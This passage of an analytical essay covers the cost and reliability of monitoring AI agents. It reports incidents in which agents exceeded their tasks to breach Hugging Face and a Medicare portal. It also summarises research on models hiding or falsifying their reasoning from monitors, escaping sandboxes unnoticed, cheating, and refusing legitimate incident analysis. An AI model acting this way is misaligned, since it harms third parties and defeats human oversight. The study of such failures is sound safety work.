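A third improvement is to settle false alarms with less human work. In the automatic permission mode described earlier, the agent usually tries another approach before a person has to intervene. If such methods resolved 95 percent of the 10,000 alarms without human review, the daily review would fall from 834 hours to about 42. *CORTEX* (2025) describes security software that closes harmless alerts by imitating analysts' past decisions, and says that such systems reportedly reduce work greatly while missing few attacks.

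The risk is that nobody checks the automatic decisions. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79 percent of respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36 percent had made them part of a defined workflow. One security consultant warns in the same report that as such software gets better at suppressing noise, its blind spots become harder to see. A company can guard against this by having people review a random sample of the alarms the software closes.

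### How banks screen card payments

Banks already make millions of these decisions. When a customer pays by card, the issuing bank's software compares details such as the amount, the shop and the location with the customer's usual spending, then approves or declines the payment in a fraction of a second. If a payment looks doubtful, the bank can ask the customer to confirm it by phone. This form of appeal takes the customer only a few seconds, because they already know the answer.

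In an invented example, software screens 1,000,000 payments of $100 each, of which 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent. If it detects 70 percent of the frauds and wrongly declines 0.5 percent of genuine payments, it stops 700 frauds and about 5,000 genuine purchases, so about one alarm in eight is correct. That share is higher than for the agent's monitor, even though the software has a much lower detection rate and its false alarm rate is only half as high. The base rate matters this much because fraud is 100 times as common here as harm was among the agent's actions.

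In this example the bank prevents $70,000 of fraud by declining about $500,000 of genuine purchases. If it earns 2 percent on each purchase, the mistakes cost it at most $10,000, so the screening is profitable for the bank. But if the shops make $30 on each sale and half of the declined customers give up, the shops lose about $75,000, which is more than the fraud prevented. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore choose a stricter threshold than one that also counts the shops' losses. The supplier of an agent's monitor has a similar incentive to be too strict if customers blame it for harm the monitor misses but barely notice the work the monitor delays.

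A monitor can judge most agent actions in seconds, as card-screening software does with payments. It can also learn from past cases, though less fully than card-screening software can. Cardholders report payments they don't recognise, which gives the bank a steady supply of frauds that its software missed. Companies that run many agents can also collect cases from actions that users refuse or reverse. But serious harm is rarer, and it may go unnoticed, such as when an agent copies a confidential file. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions for measuring how often auto mode misses such actions, while the bank in the example sees 1,000 frauds in every million payments.

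Card losses are also limited and refundable. A credit limit usually caps what a thief can spend, and American federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. The bank in the example can miss 300 frauds, refund the customers, and cover the $30,000 from its fees on $100 million of payments. A company can similarly limit financial harm by capping what an agent may spend without approval, but it cannot undo the leak of a customer record.

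## Harm that happens before anyone can respond

A monitor can correctly identify a harmful action and still prevent nothing, because the damage may be final before anyone responds. Let D be the damage an incident does per hour while it continues, t₁ the time until somebody notices, t₂ the further time until somebody stops it, and F the damage that nobody can undo. The total loss is

$$\text{loss} = D(t_1 + t_2) + F$$

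Suppose an agent deletes a file, and the team that needs it loses $1,000 of work an hour until it is restored. If the company has a backup, F is close to zero. If restoring the file takes 20 minutes, the company loses $500 when somebody notices the deletion after 10 minutes, and about $8,300 when nobody notices for eight hours.

If the agent sends $20,000 to the wrong account, the bank may be able to recall the money until the recipient withdraws it. The company can recover the full amount if an alarm alerts it before the withdrawal, but may recover nothing after that.

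Once a secret is published, there may be no time to respond. A company can limit the loss from a leaked password by changing it quickly, which makes every copy useless. It has no similar fix for a customer's medical history, because taking down the original post doesn't remove the copies.

A company can take steps in advance to make some of this damage reversible. It can back up files, and it can hold large transfers for an hour so that a slower monitor or a person has time to stop a harmful one. The hold also delays legitimate transfers, but that matters little if few of them are urgent.

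Many serious incidents also have a warning period, because the agent takes several steps before it does anything irreversible. Let w be the time from the first visible sign to the irreversible harm. A response prevents F only if t₁ + t₂, counted from that first sign, is less than w. For a single command that wipes a database with no backup, w is zero, so only a check before the command runs can help.

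### How long three incidents went unnoticed

In March 2026, an internal AI agent at Meta gave an engineer bad advice that exposed private data to other employees. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The time to notice ranged from less than two hours to 12 weeks:

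| Who could have noticed | Harm began | Noticed | Time to notice | State of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | March | Same day | Under 2 hours | Alert during the exposure |
| Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 15 | Up to 4 days | Running and correct, but slow to end the attack |
| OpenAI, for Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days | Earlier alerts read but underestimated; no review of the agents' reasoning |
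| OpenAI, for Medicare | June 18 | By August 12 | Up to 8 weeks | Found only in a later search of old records |
| Australian government | June 18 | September 11 | 12 weeks | No detection; warning email unread for a day and a half |

Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports that the Meta exposure began with a routine question to the agent and lasted about two hours. The agent proposed steps that made a large volume of company and user data visible to staff who normally lacked access. In Knowles's account, an engineer exposed the data by following those steps, whereas the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) describes an agent acting without approval. If Knowles's account is correct, having a person between the agent and the data did not prevent the harm, and a monitor that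 checked only the agent's own commands could have missed the harmful step because the engineer carried it out.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool flagged unusual network activity on June 27. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After another alert on July 5, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. They took the service offline, made repairs and restarted the evaluations on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

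The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had begun probing Hugging Face even earlier, on May 13. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event, but researchers who reviewed the evidence said the activity appeared to go beyond what the company had described.

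The agents reached the public internet again early on July 8 and first extracted data from Hugging Face's live systems on July 11, so w was just over three days even ignoring the earlier signs. OpenAI was already monitoring the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts, but it focused mainly on agents that its staff used for programming rather than on research runs like these.

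OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The three-day warning period makes this plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight. The system's usefulness against the next incident also depends on how many harmless runs it flags. And an alert would not have been enough if staff had responded as they did in June, when they read the tool's alert but let the run continue.

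After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its work and changed how it responds to alarms. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, they had let the activity continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new policy makes false alarms more disruptive, since each one that staff can't resolve in time interrupts an experiment.

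Responding within an hour would have been fast enough during the three-day warning period, but not once the attack had started. The agents were sharing working Hugging Face credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first extracted data from the company. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour. How early a monitor raises the alarm can therefore matter more than how quickly people respond.

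At 12:03 UTC on July 19, six days after the Hugging Face attack had ended, OpenAI received an alert about activity inside its own systems. Staff began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems, including access keys. The next day, the alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using language models to sort its security signals, but the attack still continued over a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has improved its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the monitor's findings had taken too long to reach a person.

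For its investigation, Hugging Face then wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The refusals were false alarms that made it harder for a victim to respond, though Hugging Face doesn't regard them as an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

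The volume of activity also makes such an attack slow to understand. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, some 700 of which took part in the attack, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Reading all the messages and files at ten seconds each would take one person about 194 hours. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found small-scale falsification in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, so even a complete reading would not have been fully reliable. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or test its claim about the new monitor.

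The Medicare breach took the longest to become known. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had documented it by August 12, after searching the records of billions of runs. The company did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. The agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of an inbox for security tips from the public. OpenAI therefore took up to eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it.

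Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The company now promises to notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

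OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or kept its access, so the delay probably added little direct harm. But until the agency knew of the weakness, it could not stop anyone else from using it. OpenAI also missed a chance to learn from the breach before its agents attacked Hugging Face three weeks later.

OpenAI is now searching its old records for similar cases. Information Age reports that the company spends more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data, and has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Reviewing these records while the agents were producing them would also have been expensive, but it could have prevented some of the harm.

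### Security failure or alignment failure

Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known control measures would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they see such incidents as primarily a security problem. They think further investment in control is likely to achieve more than further investment in alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. Much of the timeline supports their view. A security tool flagged the agents' activity two weeks before the attack, and OpenAI could have stopped the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

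Many AI safety researchers see a failure of alignment instead, because the agents pursued their task in ways nobody had intended. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assignment. OpenAI also describes the actions as misaligned with the tasks' goals. On this view, control measures don't fix the underlying problem, which will get worse as agents learn to conceal their reasoning.

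The repairs in early July give this second view some support, since the agents were back on the internet about a day after the evaluations restarted. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that OpenAI had fixed one weakness without properly isolating the agents. OpenAI later imposed much stricter network limits, which suggests that a stronger measure had been available.

The two explanations are compatible. In the earlier formula for net value, better alignment lowers p, the chance that an agent does something harmful, while monitoring and isolation reduce the harm that follows. Preliminary follow-up tests, run by OpenAI itself, suggest that p also depends on how a company sets up the agent. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI's customers receive.

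OpenAI had a reason to leave out some of its usual safeguards, because the evaluation was meant to measure what the models could do without them. A filter that refused dangerous requests would have spoiled the measurement. But OpenAI could have isolated the agents from the internet and added a monitor that only alerted staff, and the measurement would still have been valid. These two measures could have made the evaluation safer with little loss of usefulness, which supports the claim that OpenAI was well below the safety-usefulness frontier.

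### Automated share trading

Stock markets faced harm at machine speed long before AI agents. Starting on July 27, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital installed new order-routing software in stages, but it left old code on one of its eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, that server began sending unintended orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described these events in its 2013 order against the firm. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades in only six stocks, so most of the damage was final.

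Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. A separate screen displayed the firm's positions without showing their limits or raising an alarm. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

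The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning. The positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so at that pace a working limit would have stopped the trading in about one second.

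The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010, before the accident, and Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken it. The rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The European Union's technical standard for algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, has applied since 2018 and also specifies how quickly a firm's systems must raise an alarm:

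| Stage | US market access rule | EU technical standard |
|---|---|---|
| Before an order | Block orders that exceed credit or capital limits, break price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates | Limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages; disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person restarts it |
| During trading | Give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | Have both the trader and an independent risk function monitor trading in real time; raise alerts within five seconds; be able to cancel all open orders at once |
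| After trading | Review the controls regularly, with a yearly certification by the chief executive | Compare the firm's records with those of exchanges and brokers; have alerts about possible market manipulation ready by the next trading day |

The EU's five-second limit covers only the alert, and a person still has to respond. Knight's loss averaged about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes. At that rate, an alert after five seconds and another minute for someone to stop the system would have limited the loss to about $11 million, or about 2 percent of the actual loss. A working limit on Knight's positions would have saved still more. OpenAI's goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes may be adequate for an attack that takes days to prepare, but it would be far too slow for a fault like Knight's.

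The rules do slow trading. Fast traders compete over millionths of a second, so even a very short check puts a trader at a disadvantage if rivals can avoid it. Before the US rule, some brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange without the broker's checks, which was called naked access. The research firm Aite Group estimated in 2009 that it accounted for 38 percent of daily US share trading. Its popularity suggests that many traders thought the checks were worth avoiding.

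The market access rule ended naked access for everyone, so a broker that performs the checks no longer risks losing clients to one that doesn't. This eases the kind of competitive pressure that Bengio and Hinton worry about in AI. Automated systems still carry out much of the trading under both sets of rules, which suggests the checks did not destroy the value of automated trading. The exact cost of the checks is hard to isolate because trading volumes also changed for other reasons.

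Pre-order limits can also block legitimate trades. The EU standard lets a firm override a block temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, but the firm's risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. People therefore approve only a small number of unusual orders, and software checks the rest.

These limits work well in trading because software can check every order's price and size against them. Whether an agent's command is acceptable often depends on what the user meant. A company can still set numerical limits that don't require that judgement. If its agent may delete at most ten customer records a minute, and staff take an hour to notice a fault and stop the agent, it can delete no more than 600. The limit would also slow a legitimate clean-up of old records, and it would not stop an agent from publishing a single confidential one.

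## Whether monitoring keeps up as AI becomes more capable

A monitor that is good enough for this year's agent may not be good enough for next year's, even if it works as well as before. Companies tend to give more capable agents longer tasks and access to more valuable systems, so each mistake the monitor misses can do more damage.

In the earlier example, the agent earned $47.60 a task after the costs of the monitor and its false stops but before any harm. Call this amount M. With p as the share of tasks that do harm and L as the loss from each, the agent breaks even when the monitor detects a share

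$$d^* = 1 - \frac{M}{pL}$$

of the harmful tasks. If 1 task in 1,000 does harm and costs the company $100,000, the monitor has to detect 52 percent of them. Suppose the company then trusts a better agent with systems where a mistake costs $1 million. If M stays the same, the monitor has to detect 95 percent. If M also rises tenfold, 52 percent is enough again. The old monitor therefore remains good enough only while the value of the agent's work grows as fast as the expected damage.

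Longer tasks also produce more false alarms. A monitor that wrongly stops 1 harmless action in 1,000 interrupts about 9 percent of tasks with 90 actions, but 86 percent of tasks with 2,000. The monitor also has more to read, because an action late in a long task may make sense only given something the user wrote hours earlier.

Some of the new actions are also harder to judge. Any engineer can see that deleting a live database is dangerous, but judging whether a new design for the database will fail in six months may take as much skill as designing it. Many monitors use the agent's chain of thought to help with such judgements, but more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

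### A safety tax that changes with capability

These pressures could make safety more expensive with each generation of AI, while better monitors and safer models could make it cheaper. One way to compare the possibilities is to treat the safety tax as a function of capability. Let C be everything developers have invested in making a technology capable, and S(C) what they have to invest in safety to keep the risk acceptable at that level. The tax is then

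$$\tau(C) = \frac{S(C)}{C}$$

Some safety problems have solutions that engineers can keep applying at little cost. Fire-resistant materials, for instance, still work in buildings much larger than those they were first used in. In such cases S levels off, and the tax falls as C grows. Computer security, by contrast, needs continual work because each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Even there, the tax rises only if S grows faster than C.

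The figures below are invented, but they show how differently the tax could develop:

| Shape | Tax at C = 100 | Tax at C = 1,000 | Tax at C = 10,000 | What it means for the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 20% | 2% | 0.2% | The optimists about monitoring are increasingly right |
| Peak, then fall | 10% | 50% | 10% | Early success is a poor guide to the hardest period |
| Ever rising | 10% | 20% | 40% | The trade-off gets worse with each generation |

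If the tax falls, a company that can afford to monitor its agents today will find it easier later. If it keeps rising, developers will eventually have to stop increasing capability or accept more risk. A tax that rises to a peak and then falls is the most difficult case, because companies would gain confidence while it was low and then face its highest level under strong competition. They would need to agree in advance to pay it. Google DeepMind expects oversight of more capable agents to cost more, which is consistent with all three cases as long as capability grows too.

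One argument for a peak in the safety tax concerns catastrophes for humanity rather than a company's ordinary losses. An AI about as capable as a person has few ways of causing such a catastrophe, since it would struggle to build its own power base or run a leading laboratory in secret. A somewhat superhuman AI has more ways, and it might also arrive when AI is speeding up capability research more than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure. Later, researchers might know how to build minds that think safely by design and need little supervision, and the tax would fall.

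Nobody has measured any part of this curve. The fall at the end depends on AI doing much of the safety research, which helps only if people can tell whether the results are sound. New methods of building AI could make earlier safety work obsolete. S depends on how much risk people accept, so each level of risk has its own curve. As long as nobody knows how hard the problem is, a developer can't tell which level of risk its spending is enough to meet.

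### What a monitor learns from written reasoning

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) explains that AI models, like people, have to think through complex problems in steps, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought can intervene when it reveals a worrying intention. A programming agent might write that it will delete a failing test because it can't fix the fault, which shows its intention much more clearly than the deletion alone would.

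Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses the broader idea of monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Monitorability therefore depends partly on the agent. The same monitor can catch one agent far more often than another that does equal harm.

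OpenAI tried to measure this property in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), a study by Guan, Wang and colleagues. They used three kinds of test:

- **Intervention tests** change something in a task, for example by adding a hint to the answer. If the change alters what the agent does, the monitor has to recognise that the change was the reason.
- **Process tests** use problems that have only a few workable solutions. The monitor has to identify which method the agent used.
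- **Outcome-property tests** look for a property that the researchers can establish from the result, such as whether an agent cheated on a programming task that it could not complete honestly. The monitor has to detect that property.

A monitor's score is its detection rate multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a hint changed the agent's answer in 400 cases out of 1,000. A monitor that flags 320 of them and wrongly flags 30 of the other 600 scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it leaves no negative case alone. The scores are only as reliable as the labels, and in complicated tasks researchers may disagree about whether an agent misbehaved.

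Guan and colleagues found that monitors did substantially better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and outputs. Most leading models at the time were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length, probably because longer reasoning is more likely to include the reasons for an action. Further reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results, did not noticeably reduce monitorability at the scale OpenAI then used.

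They also had a weaker model monitor a stronger agent. Giving the weaker model more computing time made it a better monitor, and each increase helped more when it could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and letting the monitor read its reasoning about them improved the results further. A company may therefore be able to keep up with a stronger agent by spending more on an older monitor. This spending is part of the safety tax, and it will improve monitoring less if the agent's reasoning becomes unreadable.

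### The monitorability tax

A large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons for longer can be equally capable, so companies can choose between them. Guan and colleagues found that the smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power in total. They call this extra computing power the monitorability tax.

Suppose the company with the live software pays 40 cents in computing for each task the large model does, and 90 cents when the smaller model does it equally well. The monitor detects 80 percent of the large model's harmful tasks and 90 percent of the smaller model's. The smaller model also produces more reasoning for the monitor to read, which adds 10 cents a task. The monitorability tax is therefore 60 cents a task.

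If 1 task in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful task causes a loss of L, the better detection prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.10 × L, or L/10,000, per task. At 60 cents per task, the company breaks even when L is $6,000. If L is $100,000, it spends 60 cents to save $10. If L is $1,000, it would save only 10 cents, so it should keep the large model.

The tax raises the computing cost of each task from 40 cents to a dollar. That increase is 150 percent of the original computing cost but 1.2 percent of the $50 that each task is worth, so the tax can look prohibitive or trivial depending on the budget it comes from. Longer reasoning also takes time, which could matter more than the money in a job where customers are waiting.

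The company can't switch to a smaller model for tasks so hard that only the largest model can do them, and only when it reasons at full length. For those tasks, the company can reduce the risk only by improving the monitor or restricting the agent.

### Written reasoning as a weakening signal

Researchers have warned that access to a model's reasoning might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by some forty researchers, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, describes the chain of thought as a unique opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave. It accepts that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed. Because the opportunity might be fragile, the paper asks developers to consider how their choices in building a model would affect it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier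 Model Forum, likewise expects that technical and commercial pressures could end this opportunity.

Taylor (2026) and four AISI colleagues interviewed 25 experts for the report *Loss of Oversight* and identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. Models might reason in internal states instead of text, store memories in a form that people can't read, or recognise a test and behave differently during it. The report concludes that oversight will probably get worse unless somebody intervenes, though it doesn't claim that any one of these changes will happen. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, and that the experts disagree about whether models will move their reasoning out of text.

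Models show less of their reasoning if they can solve harder problems without writing it out, or if they can better control what they write. In March 2026, the second risk looked small. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about the content of its reasoning only 0.3 percent of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI said its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor, but cautioned that this might change.

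OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, was harder to monitor than its predecessors. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* summarises the company's tests. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about what to write in it in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The March figure isn't comparable because it used longer texts. When OpenAI told Astra that somebody was monitoring its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less. In some of its successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning. These tests show what Astra can do under particular instructions, and OpenAI denies that Astra routinely deceives users.

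AISI reviewed the model independently. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the institute also found Astra more opaque than earlier models. In December AISI published a wider set of results. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

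The clearest change is in how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the results, Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Those earlier models had to write out their reasoning to solve a problem that takes such a student 20 minutes, but Astra does not.

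Outside researchers reached a similar result with different tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the tasks Astra completes half the time without written reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast a length of about 30 minutes for the end of the decade. Neither measurement shows that a model can plan a complicated act of sabotage without written reasoning, since sabotage differs from a mathematics problem and may take far longer than 40 minutes.

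凤凰网科技 reports that recent models got better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Monitoring should therefore still reveal a good deal when an agent reasons at length about a long task.

OpenAI's later research suggests that the decline is likely to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models reason better without text when their basic training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Developers pursue both for other reasons, so monitorability can fall even if nobody wants it to. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over its reasoning. The study behind the March figure had found that one form of reinforcement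 learning sharply reduced that control, so the effect probably depends on how developers do the training. Pachocki's team call their two measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

### When reading more makes a monitor worse

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when it was given only the record of actions, and 51 percent when it was also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its published account or say how many records were compared.

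In the earlier example with a $100,000 loss, the company would make $28.60 a task if the monitor missed 19 percent of harmful tasks, but lose $3.40 a task if it missed 51 percent. The additional evidence would therefore make the agent worth deploying.

This is nearly the opposite of what Guan and colleagues found, but both results can be right, because a chain of thought helps the monitor when it contains an admission and hurts when it contains a plausible excuse that the monitor accepts. Anthropic's automatic permission mode hides the agent's explanations from the monitor so that such excuses can't influence it. Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* reports similar research, in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue that something was wrong.

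Models also leave things that influenced them out of their written reasoning. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment reported by Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Later research found that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it, so these figures probably overstate how much the reasoning omits. When AISI tested models for cheating, every model tried to cheat, often without discussing it in its chain of thought.

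If an agent's reasoning becomes less reliable as evidence, a company can monitor its actions instead. Taylor and his co-authors call this a floor for oversight. It works when an action is plainly harmful, but they don't consider it sufficient alone. AISI tested it by having models try to leave a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor read only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused in 64 percent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. A newer model from an unnamed developer succeeded in 32 percent of its attempts, so success rates have not risen steadily. The monitor also caught nearly every attempt that needed the most complicated steps.

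Such tests also have a weakness, because a model may suspect that it is being tested. Exame reports an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 84 percent of attempts at one test, compared with 5 to 24 percent in real programming work. Test results may overstate how careful a model is in ordinary use if it behaves well because it suspects a test, or understate it if the model treats a simulation as a game.

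### Safer agents that are harder to monitor

Harm does not necessarily increase when models become harder to monitor. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor. In the formula for net value, expected harm is p(1 − d)L, so a lower p can offset a lower d. If harm becomes half as frequent and the monitor misses 20 percent of it instead of 10, the company's expected loss stays the same.

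OpenAI has some evidence of such an improvement. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. But a monitor raises fewer warnings if it fails to notice misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on LessWrong, therefore argues that the loss of monitorability invalidates some of OpenAI's other safety results.

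Tests that examine behaviour directly avoid this problem, and one of them suggests the opposite. In simulations by AISI, Astra went beyond its assignment and completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when the instructions ruled out everything not listed. Whether p is falling therefore depends on the task and on how clearly the company writes its instructions. A company that sees fewer alarms can't assume that its agents have become safer.

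### Whether better monitors can make up the difference

Optimists answer that monitors improve along with agents, so the gap between them need not grow. If a monitor always needs about 5 percent of the agent's computing power, monitoring adds about 5 percent to the running cost at every level of capability. That cost can also fall, as it did for Anthropic's conversation classifiers.

Checking work may also be easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 equals 8,051. Similarly, a modest monitor can confirm that a customer table still exists after a complicated change to the live software. If most serious harm is this easy to recognise, a monitor can supervise an agent much more capable than itself, and the safety tax could fall for a long time.

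The monitor's advantage shrinks when the harm comes from flaws in the work itself. To find hidden flaws in a new payment system, a monitor has to understand the design, not just check that the database tables still exist, and the agent that wrote the system may understand it better. The argument that monitoring can keep up is therefore strongest for deletions, payments and leaks, and weakest for research and complex engineering, where a more capable agent would add most.

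Using the newest model as the monitor brings back the risk that it shares blind spots with the model it monitors, as AISI warned after GPT-6.2 Astra missed many of GPT-6 Astra's violations. An older model or a competitor's model may share fewer of those blind spots, but it may also be less capable. For a time, OpenAI asked AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, and AISI believed this limited how effective and comparable its evaluations could be.

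Companies may find other evidence to replace the chain of thought. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity, which would not depend on what the model writes. Simple versions already work in some products, but Taylor and his co-authors think the more advanced methods are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. *Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic, giving a very high chance that chain-of-thought monitoring will no longer meet OpenAI's needs within a year. AISI still regards monitoring as useful, according to 凤凰网科技, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

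### The price of readable reasoning

Developers can slow the decline if they accept some trade-offs. They could reject a design that makes a model more capable by moving its reasoning out of text, or avoid training that gives the model more control over what it writes. With either choice, the developer incurs a monitorability tax while building the model.

Safety methods can conflict with each other. The Frontier Model Forum discusses process supervision, in which developers train a model on the steps of its reasoning as well as on its final answer. This might make the model safer, but it might also make the model's reasoning less informative to a monitor. The forum leaves open whether developers should use the method anyway.

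Competition makes these drawbacks harder to accept. TNW (2026), a technology news site, describes reports that OpenAI limited what people could see of Astra's workings to make it more capable. OpenAI has not confirmed these reports. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. In 2025, people from both sides of this dispute had signed the warning that access to models' reasoning is fragile.

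A decline would be worse if nobody noticed it. AISI points out that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes tests of monitors that could indicate how much and what kind of monitoring a company needs before it can safely use a powerful agent. Redwood Research proposes that companies report how many steps of reasoning their models can carry out without producing anything readable, and that outsiders verify the reports. Verification might need only staff interviews and a channel for whistleblowers, so companies could keep their designs secret. The reports would cover models that a company uses only internally. A developer that had kept its own models' reasoning readable could find out whether its rivals had done the same.

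## What happened when AI companies restricted or reopened access

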